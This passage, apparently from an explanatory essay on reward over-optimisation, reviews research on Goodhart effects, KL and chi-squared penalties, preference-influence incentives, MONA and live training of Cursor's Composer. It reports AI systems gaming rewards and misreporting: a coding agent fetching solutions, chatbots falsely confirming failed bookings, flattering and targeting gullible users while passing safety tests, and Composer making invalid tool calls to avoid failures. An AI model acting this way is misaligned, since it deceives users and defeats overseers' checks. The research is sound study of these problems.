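| 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 |

Each extra signal improves the final result, but even with three of the four, the designer ends up worse off than at the start. If the total had started at 12, two signals would have been enough for an improvement. An agent with an incomplete reward is therefore more likely to help someone who is doing badly than someone who is doing well.

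Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute outside the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the agent could lower it slightly to raise a rewarded attribute. They also prove that total utility will fall below any given level if a neglected attribute can fall far enough and unlimited gains in one attribute can't make up for unlimited losses in another.

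The model assumes that the agent can no longer improve one part of a person's life without making another worse, but most people haven't reached that point. Someone who starts walking to work may get fitter, sleep better and feel happier all at once, and a fitness agent can do a lot of good before it runs out of such changes. After that, more steps and more sleep take time from seeing her friends and practising the piano, which her watch doesn't record.

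### Measuring the rise and fall

In 2022, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran the standard experiment on over-optimisation. They tested how much a chatbot's real quality drops when developers train it too hard against a reward model. Asking people often enough would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised language models against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

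They tried two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other was ordinary reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the gains turn into losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the model is no better than before optimisation. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The smaller reward model's score kept rising after the gold score began to fall, so the decline was not visible from that score alone.

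Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at about the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

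Gao and colleagues link α to the regressional form of Goodhart's law and β mostly to the extremal form. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop being useful.

The experiment used a reward model as its ground truth, so it leaves out the gap between people's ratings and what they want. A step count needs no network to predict it, so it avoids prediction error, but the gap between steps and health remains. When software estimates a signal, for instance by inferring a user's satisfaction from her messages, both problems are present.

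*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. A simple parabola in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

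√( min(log M, K) )

Optimisation can be modelled as picking the best of many random draws. The best of n draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can't identify anything better than the best of those. Optimising beyond K ≈ log M gains nothing and risks fitting the reward model's mistakes.

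Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Under both √log M and log M, more data brings steeply diminishing returns. If the gain follows √log M exactly, doubling the gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The rule has not yet been tested with human raters or by training a policy. If it holds for signals as infrequent as exam results, collecting more of them will be a slow way to make hard optimisation safe.

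*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, which covers any reward that depends on outcomes rather than on the agent's actions, including Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards. It gives conditions under which virtually any such reward leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophic outcomes. It also proves that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. These results are theoretical, so how much they matter in practice depends on whether the conditions hold for real agents and tasks.

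Gao and colleagues did not expect to see the adversarial form, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately. Coding agents now do something close to it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviews how an agent from Alibaba's Qwen family attempted programming tasks that rewarded it for passing tests. In 4.3% of attempts, the agent fetched an existing solution instead of working one out. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, against 60% for all attempts, so looking up the answer earned the reward more often than average.

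The team then filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored how the agent worked as well as whether the tests passed. On three versions of a standard programming benchmark, the share of tasks the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. This is the feedback on the process that Shah wanted to keep. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as an agent improves, so the checks have to improve with it. Software records every command a coding agent runs, but most of what happens between a tutor's advice and a pupil's exam goes unrecorded.

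### Stopping early

If benefit rises and then falls, training should stop near the peak, but designers can see only the signal during training, not the benefit. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that works without seeing it, provided the designer knows roughly how far the signal can be from the goal.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. The total reward is then a weighted sum of those frequencies, so a reward function gives a direction in the space of frequencies, and training moves the policy in that direction. If the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true goal's is less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy also makes progress towards the goal. But the frequencies have limits (none can fall below zero, for example). When the policy reaches a limit, it has to move along it, and that new direction may lead away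 from the goal.

The stopping rule follows from this picture. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction gains cos φ of proxy reward per unit moved. In the worst case, the true goal lies a further θ away from the step, so the true gain is cos(φ + θ). This turns negative when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is when cos φ falls below sin θ, so training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit moved falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop at half the maximum rate. If θ is 10 degrees, it can continue until the rate is down to about 17% of the maximum.

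Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs. With it, the fall never happened, but stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss arises because the rule guards against the worst goal consistent with θ, and the actual goal is usually not the worst one.

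The rule also fails if the true angle θ is larger than the designer assumed, and the result can then be as bad as with no rule at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ with an expensive but trustworthy measure such as expert judgement. For a fitness agent, that might mean having doctors examine a sample of users. Their judgement would then limit how hard the agent may pursue the watch's readings, but it would not be part of the reward.

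### Staying close to a trusted policy

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve the score at any given KL distance. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that such penalties can do better if they measure the right distance.

A stricter definition of reward hacking starts from a trusted policy, such as the way doctors usually prescribe or people usually drive. A good proxy is one that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it would be under the trusted policy. In a traffic simulator, for instance, higher average speed correlates with shorter journey times when people drive normally. But an agent that controlled some of the cars and maximised average speed learned to block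 the slip roads, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while everyone else waited.

Their theorem gives a minimum for the improvement in true reward. Let r be the correlation under the trusted policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) )

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from the trusted policy's. If r is 0.8, the proxy has gained 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the true gain is at least −0.25, so the theorem no longer rules out harm.

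The χ² divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy takes actions that the trusted policy hardly ever took. In the heavy-tailed example above, the KL divergence fell to 0.00015 as the policy pursued rarer and larger rewards. The χ² divergence stayed at about 100, so a penalty based on it would still constrain the policy.

The other change is to compare the situations a policy leads to, as well as the actions it takes. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with simulated type 1 diabetes patients, where the agent sets insulin doses and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost the same as the trusted one, but over time the patient's blood glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. The table gives the true reward, which measures the patient's health, in thousands (closer to zero is better).

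| Training method | True reward |
|---|---|
| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 |
| Trusted policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The penalty on actions prevented the disaster but did not improve on the trusted policy. The χ² penalty on situations and actions achieved about 86% of the available improvement. In a simulated pandemic, where the agent set the level of lockdown, the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the improvement available there.

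These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they use the penalty strength that turned out best on the true reward, which a real designer can't see. The theorem gives a formula for the strength, but the formula needs r, the correlation between the signal and the true goal, which is as hard to know as θ. The theorem also covers only policies that never do anything the trusted policy would never do. That restriction is sensible for insulin doses, but if the trusted policy had been the way people play chess, it would have kept AlphaZero from finding many of the moves that surprised chess players.

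## When does raising the signal mean changing the person?

Suppose a chatbot's reward is a user's satisfaction rating. It can earn higher ratings by giving better answers, or by making the user easier to satisfy, for example by persuading her that nobody else would advise her any better. The influence incentive is the advantage an agent gains by changing the person who produces its signal. It exists when the reward depends on the person's beliefs, tastes or mood, the agent's actions can alter these, and the change brings enough extra reward to outweigh whatever the agent gives up to make it. Changing the person may then be the easiest way to raise the signal.

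Changing people isn't wrong in itself. A language tutor is supposed to change what its pupils can do, and a fitness agent can improve its user's heart health without changing what counts as a good reading. But when the signal is a rating, a like or a purchase, it depends on the user's own judgment, so an agent that changes her tastes also changes the standard its later actions have to meet.

### Reward functions that change with the person

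Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function R. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that a single R doesn't suit people, whose preferences change, sometimes because of the agent. They replace it with what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

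⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Each θ in the set Θ is a cognitive state of the person, which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as beliefs, preferences and emotions. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score she gives that step while in state θ, so she can score the same step differently at different times.

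Their example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now would score that at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, though, and in that state he scores them at +100. If the system stops, he goes back to normal. Count doing nothing as 0, and suppose the system adds up each day's reward as Bob scores it on the day. Over ten days, converting him on the first day and carrying on earns

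−100 + 9 × 100 = 800

while leaving him alone earns 0. Over two days the total is exactly zero, so conversion pays only from the third day.

Whether a system has influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise, so Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that always does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy optimal under it makes the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have under inaction. Adding up each day's rewards creates such an incentive in Bob's case. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks add up rewards in roughly the same way, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

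### Which Bob should be the judge?

One fix is to score everything by Bob's original preferences, so that the system leaves him alone, as most people would want. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it keeps him one, and if he later returns to normal and wants it to stop, it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

A system that relies on someone's original preferences can also lead that person to abandon them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that serves his original ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one permanently, even though he is unhappy.

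Letting the final Bob set the reward is worse. He scores every conspiracy theory at +100, including the one that converted him, so the system is rewarded for manipulating him even if it plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles standard RLHF, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. Their argument complicates the case for delaying ratings until the consequences are known. A user who rates a health assistant after six months knows far more about the results, but her judgment may also have been influenced by six months of its advice.

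They compare eight objectives, each of which gives a different version of the person authority:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores everything she wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Locks in her early preferences |
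| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the agent | Gives no credit for helping her do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the agent leaves her development unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, with no planning ahead | Less capable, and some influence pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Someone has to make that choice |
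| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

The paper's own proposal is ParetoUD. A policy qualifies if every reachable version of the person would score it at least as highly as inaction. From the qualifying policies, the designer picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This protects both versions of Bob, but they disagree so completely that only inaction qualifies.

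The formalism can't settle the choice, because the same numbers can describe very different situations. Suppose a heavy drinker would score being pressed to stop at −100 but, once sober, would score it at +100, and that he would relapse if the pressure ended. His case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, but most people would say that the drinker was rescued and Bob was corrupted. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that their own example can be retold in ways that make the influence look desirable. They also assume that everyone's reward functions are known exactly, so better data about preferences wouldn't solve the problem.

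They admit that their formalism leaves out preferences about one's own preferences. Bob can score conspiracy theories, but he can't directly score his own conversion to believing them. That may be a serious omission, since much of what people object to is probably how he was converted. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people without a theory of changing selves still help one another in ways that most find acceptable.

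### Why the planning horizon doesn't settle it

Influencing a person often lowers reward at first and raises it later, so an agent that plans only a short way ahead has less reason to do it. Suppose a user rates a candid coaching app at 0.6 a day. The app could spend ten days wearing down her belief that she can manage alone. She would rate it at 0.4 a day during that time and 0.7 a day afterwards. The app would lose 2.0 over the ten days and then gain 0.1 a day, so the influence increases total reward only if the app plans more than 30 days ahead.

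The discount factor γ has the same effect. With γ at 0.9 per day, the ten bad days lower the discounted reward by 1.30, and all the later gains raise it by only 0.35. With γ at 0.99, the loss is 1.91 and the gain is 9.04. A fitness agent needs a γ of about 0.99 before a slow change in heart rate has much effect on its choices. With a planning horizon long enough to be useful for long-term health, the agent would therefore also gain reward from slowly influencing its user.

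Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people with two possible cognitive states, where one action permanently switches the person from the first to the second. If the average long-run reward available after the switch is higher than the best available without it, an agent that maximizes the sum of real-time rewards will have an influence incentive once its horizon is long enough.

Short horizons also have a problem, because some ways of influencing people raise the signal immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces readers' trust in the site over the following months. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses it every time, while one with a longer horizon can learn that it drives readers away. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

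### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots learn to exploit users' feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta whose safety training already made it behave well in almost all of their tests. They built four environments with a total of 128,000 different opening situations.

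| Environment | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | Asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To hide the failure or discourage the trip |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks |
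| Political-questions | Asks about a divisive topic in a way that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

A second language model played the users and gave the feedback. After each round, the team collected the conversations that got an especially good or bad reaction and trained the chatbot on them with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. It suits real products because it can learn from single ratings without comparisons between replies. The new version then talked to the simulated users, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

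The booking environment shows most clearly how this happens. The tool returns an error that the user can't see, and if the chatbot admits the error, the user tends to give a thumbs-down. Training taught the chatbot to avoid this by claiming that the booking had gone through, continuing to ask for details, or suggesting that the trip was a bad idea, for example because of the weather in New York. Users would have penalised the false claim if they had rated the chatbot after finding that they had no booking, but they rated it during the conversation.

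The four environments differ in whether and how the chatbot changes the person. The therapy-talk users already wanted encouragement, so the chatbot only had to find out what they would reward. In the booking environment, it changed what the user believed. Action-advice comes closest to Bob's case, because the chatbot's first message affected whether the user tried the harmful thing. The simulation then gave users who tried it a good experience, which raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this feedback is unrealistic for most people.

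### The 2% who were easiest to exploit

In therapy-talk, Williams and colleagues dropped the assumption that every user rewards bad advice. A "gameable" group of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and the rest rated it badly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot learned to give that group harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice.

As in the two-type example, the chatbot was rewarded for singling out a minority even though this raised the average rating only slightly. Each user's background notes suggested either that he was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that he made his own decisions. The chatbot gave opposite advice to two users whose notes were nearly identical except for that trait. The team reports that it still targeted gameable users when the notes didn't describe them as gullible.

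Targeting also made the harm hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users and the original. Even chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored no worse than the original. These tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, and an outside auditor wouldn't know what they were.

### Two attempts to fix the chatbot

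Williams and colleagues tried continuing the chatbot's safety training while it learned from users. They mixed in examples from two public collections of human judgements about safe and helpful answers, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so the developers might have thought the chatbot was safer when it was about as harmful as before.

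The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones from the training data, whatever rating the user had given. The team tried four versions: a general instruction to spot harm, a written list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and one that used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, though no version was best in every case.

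In the booking environment, filtering changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and more often steered users away from booking at all. Users would soon have discovered the false claims, but a user talked out of a trip may never learn why the chatbot discouraged it.

The judge also passed borderline conversations in therapy-talk and political-questions, and the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from them, even though the judge caught most of the harmful conversations there. In the other two environments, the judge often failed to recognise the harm.

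The team also asked the trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not been trained to do. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. This is weak evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. But it suggests that a developer who checks this reasoning could be reassured about harmful advice.

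### How far these results reach

This study used small chatbots and simulated users. The team repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose there too. Preliminary tests with a different training method also gave similar results. Neither check measures how many real people would reward harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues argue that the exact number matters less than it seems, because the chatbots learned harmful behaviour even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it. That is a fair reply as long as real users who would reward it also leave clues that a chatbot can recognise.

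Williams and colleagues point to a study with real people that ran at about the same time as theirs, in which Wen and colleagues found that RLHF could lead models to mislead human raters about factual and programming questions. Williams and colleagues think that training on users' feedback should be easier to exploit than training on paid raters' feedback, because a model usually knows nothing about a paid rater but can learn a good deal about a user. The best-known case in a real product is a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users.

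The experiments provide little evidence about slow influence because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The team also tried training over ten exchanges, but the training was too unstable to make the chatbot noticeably more harmful. They expect, but have not shown, that better long-horizon training methods would make manipulation more effective.

### Competing for customers, votes and likes

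In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a milder version of the same pattern with a different method. They trained two open models of about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people with different personalities each chose between two messages.

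The researchers used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on whichever message most of the audience preferred. Text feedback does that and also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of both messages. The researchers prompted the models to stay truthful.

In the table, a gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50 percentage points. The other columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to misrepresent the product or contain disinformation. Human evaluators checked GPT-4o's accuracy.

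| Task and model | Gain, rejection fine-tuning (points) | Gain, text feedback (points) | Misstatements before | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.26 | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.41 | 3.04 | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.16 | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
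| Social media, Qwen | 5.44 | 7.51 | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.82 | 2.43 | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Misstatements rose in five of the six rows. The training also made election messages more populist. For example, text feedback raised the share of populist statements from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Social media posts also encouraged unsafe behaviour more often after training.

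The abstract makes the tradeoff between sales and honesty look simpler than it is. It pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama trained with text feedback. The percentage increases also start from low levels. Llama's 14.0% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, about three more in every thousand. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's posts won more readers and contained less disinformation. The results support a general tendency for misstatements to rise, but not by a fixed amount for each extra sale.

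The simulated audience preferred the trained model's product descriptions about as often as real people did. El and Zou showed people pairs of descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. People chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), compared with 55.9% in the simulation. They said which description would make them likelier to buy, but didn't spend any money.

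The false claims were often small. One model described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material, and another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Like the false booking confirmations, these messages changed what people believed, not what they wanted. The audience also chose before any product arrived. If the reward had subtracted returned goods, the false claim about silicone might have lowered the reward more than it raised it, but voters have no equivalent way to return a candidate's claims.

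Later research has started to measure manipulation in real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, UK and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Some of the decisions had real stakes. Unlike the work of Williams and colleagues, the study doesn't train models on users' feedback.

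### Ignoring the route through the person

One response is to let the person's preferences change but avoid rewarding the agent for those changes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the environment, such as someone's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want it to be and easy for an agent to damage if it tries.

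They draw the situation as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An agent has a reason to control a delicate variable if some chain of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to its reward. Their method cuts the arrows into the delicate variable when it calculates the reward. It scores an action a as

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is the value the delicate variable would have had if the agent had taken a harmless default action ā instead. In Bob's case, ā is doing nothing and Z_ā is Bob's natural state, so the system scores every conspiracy theory at −100 and never shows him one.

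Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the path-specific objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short one, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to earn the 10. Under the path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

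Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender system, where users grew more interested in whatever articles they saw. The method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Removing the incentive stops the agent from steering people to raise its reward, but if the articles a user finds most interesting also radicalise him, the agent will still radicalise him by recommending them. The method is safe only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that unplanned side effects are unlikely to harm it, which they say is hard to prove.

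Making an agent ignore its effect on people's preferences requires a causal model of the person. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't provide that model, because nobody can observe a user reading this week's recommendations with the tastes she would have had if last week's had been different. Designers have to simulate her or make further assumptions. Such an agent also gets no reward for improving people's preferences, which would rule out some of the most useful things a tutor does, such as giving a pupil a taste for reading.

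### Penalising the change itself

Another response is to predict how a system will change people's preferences and charge it for the change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's tastes and each item as vectors, u and x, and define engagement as u·x, calculated in the same way as the film ratings in the earlier example. They train a model on past clicks to predict how a user's tastes will shift under a recommender that nobody has yet released. The recommender is then trained to maximise

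u_now·x + u_start·x + u_natural·x

Here u_now represents her current tastes, u_start her initial tastes, and u_natural the tastes she would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. An item that appeals only to tastes the system has created scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

They tested this on simulated users whose tastes moved towards whatever they expected to enjoy more. The simulation also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so steering people towards those tastes increased engagement. The table shows total engagement over ten steps, measured against each set of tastes.

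| Recommender | Present tastes | Starting tastes | Natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-sighted recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by changing users' tastes so that they liked its items. Judged by their original tastes, those items were worth nothing. With the penalty, users' tastes stayed much closer to where they had started. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but this is less impressive than it looks because the penalised system was trained to maximise that sum. The drop in engagement of about 30% is more informative, and it would matter to a company that sells advertising.

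These results used the simulation's true rules for how tastes change, which no real company would know. When the team used rules learned from click data instead, the ranking stayed the same, but the worst system, the unpenalised long-sighted recommender, got an estimated score of 7.17 when its true score was 3.36.

In practice, the penalty works only as well as the company's model of its users. A model that can predict which recommendations would shift someone's tastes is also what a company would need to shift them on purpose, which is close to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry. The starting and natural tastes aren't necessarily good ones either. A recommender that introduced someone to a kind of music she came to love would be penalized for it until the designers added that change to their list of safe ones.

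### Short horizons with an overseer's approval

Since a long horizon makes slow influence pay, a designer could shorten the agent's horizon and let a person do the looking ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", propose this for any trick that takes several steps. Instead of adding up present and future rewards, a MONA agent maximises only

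r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent collects nothing from rewards that arrive after the step, so it has no reason to take an action now that sets up an undeserved reward later. The coaching app would gain nothing by wearing down its user's confidence, unless the overseer approved of doing so.

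MONA was tested on tasks where an agent first writes the tests for a program and then writes the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to write tests that almost any program would pass, so it received high reward for poor programs. The MONA agent received less reward, but its programs did much better on tests that the researchers had held back. This improvement didn't require anyone to recognise the trick.

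MONA doesn't remove tricks that take a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues name flattery as one of them. That limits its use against the behaviour Williams and colleagues found in therapy-talk, where each conversation lasted only one exchange. MONA fits action-advice better, because the chatbot there benefited from ratings that users gave after acting on its message. The overseer is also a person the agent can influence. If approval depends on how convincing an action looks, the agent gains by making bad actions look good.

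MONA also conflicts directly with grounded rewards. Its approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When it does, the agent could again gain by steering those events, and the team found that multi-step tricks can return. But approval given in advance is the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to avoid. An overseer would have marked down a move like AlphaGo's 37th against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback and don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think the danger from strategies nobody understands is still limited.

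Byrnes thinks MONA is too limiting for the agents he worries about. Those agents are supposed to be valuable because they can work out, through long trial and error, how to do things that no person knows how to do. An agent that learns only plans its overseer already thinks are good would rarely do that. A developer who used MONA would also have to compete with others who didn't. His objection is weaker for an AI tutor or fitness coach, whose users mostly need familiar advice that suits them and arrives at the right time. An experienced teacher can usually recognise a good next lesson, even if she can't predict the exam result.

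## What has happened in products trained on their users' behaviour?

The simulated users in the last section behaved as their designers expected people to behave. Companies with products don't need to simulate users, and several have trained on what their customers do, click or complain about. Enough is public about these products to show what improved, what went wrong and who noticed.

### A new coding agent every five hours

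Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes a request in plain English, reads the project's files, runs commands and edits the code. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person giving the orders, so Cursor now also trains Composer on live use. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can also sometimes work out that its environment is fake, and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

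Each live training cycle starts with billions of tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes) from people's sessions with the current version. Software turns users' reactions into rewards, and the training step uses them to adjust the model's weights. The engineers run the new version through their standard tests and release it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. As with Cursor's autocomplete model, the short cycle keeps the data current. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

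In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and replies came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates. If the changes are relative and 70 of every 100 edits used to stay, about 71.6 do now. That is a small gain, though a company that could repeat it every few weeks would soon have a much better product. The measures of edits and follow-ups are also close to what the agent trains on, and an edit with a bug that nobody finds for a month counts as one that stayed.

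### Two ways to avoid a bad mark

Composer also learned to protect its reward without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, so that the failure would not count.

Suppose a good result earns a reward of 1, a bad one earns −1, and the chance of a good result is p. An honest attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below one half. Cursor at first discarded examples with broken tool calls, so a broken call earned 0 and was the better choice on any task with worse than even odds. It fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which earn −1, so an honest attempt can no longer do worse than a broken call.

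The other trick was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants some of this, since a question is better than a confident guess about an ambiguous request. But the reward never penalised asking too much, and Jackson and colleagues say that without a correction the rate of editing drops steeply. They saw this in their monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, though they don't describe the change.

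Cursor's autocomplete model can also avoid a negative reward by showing no suggestion, which earns 0. This does little harm because the programmer just keeps typing, but someone who asks an agent to fix a bug and gets a question back still has the bug. One remedy would be to give each question a negative reward. If that reward were -0.2 in the example above, the agent would make the edit whenever p was above 40%, instead of 50%.

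### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues think reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done are less forgiving, and they write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

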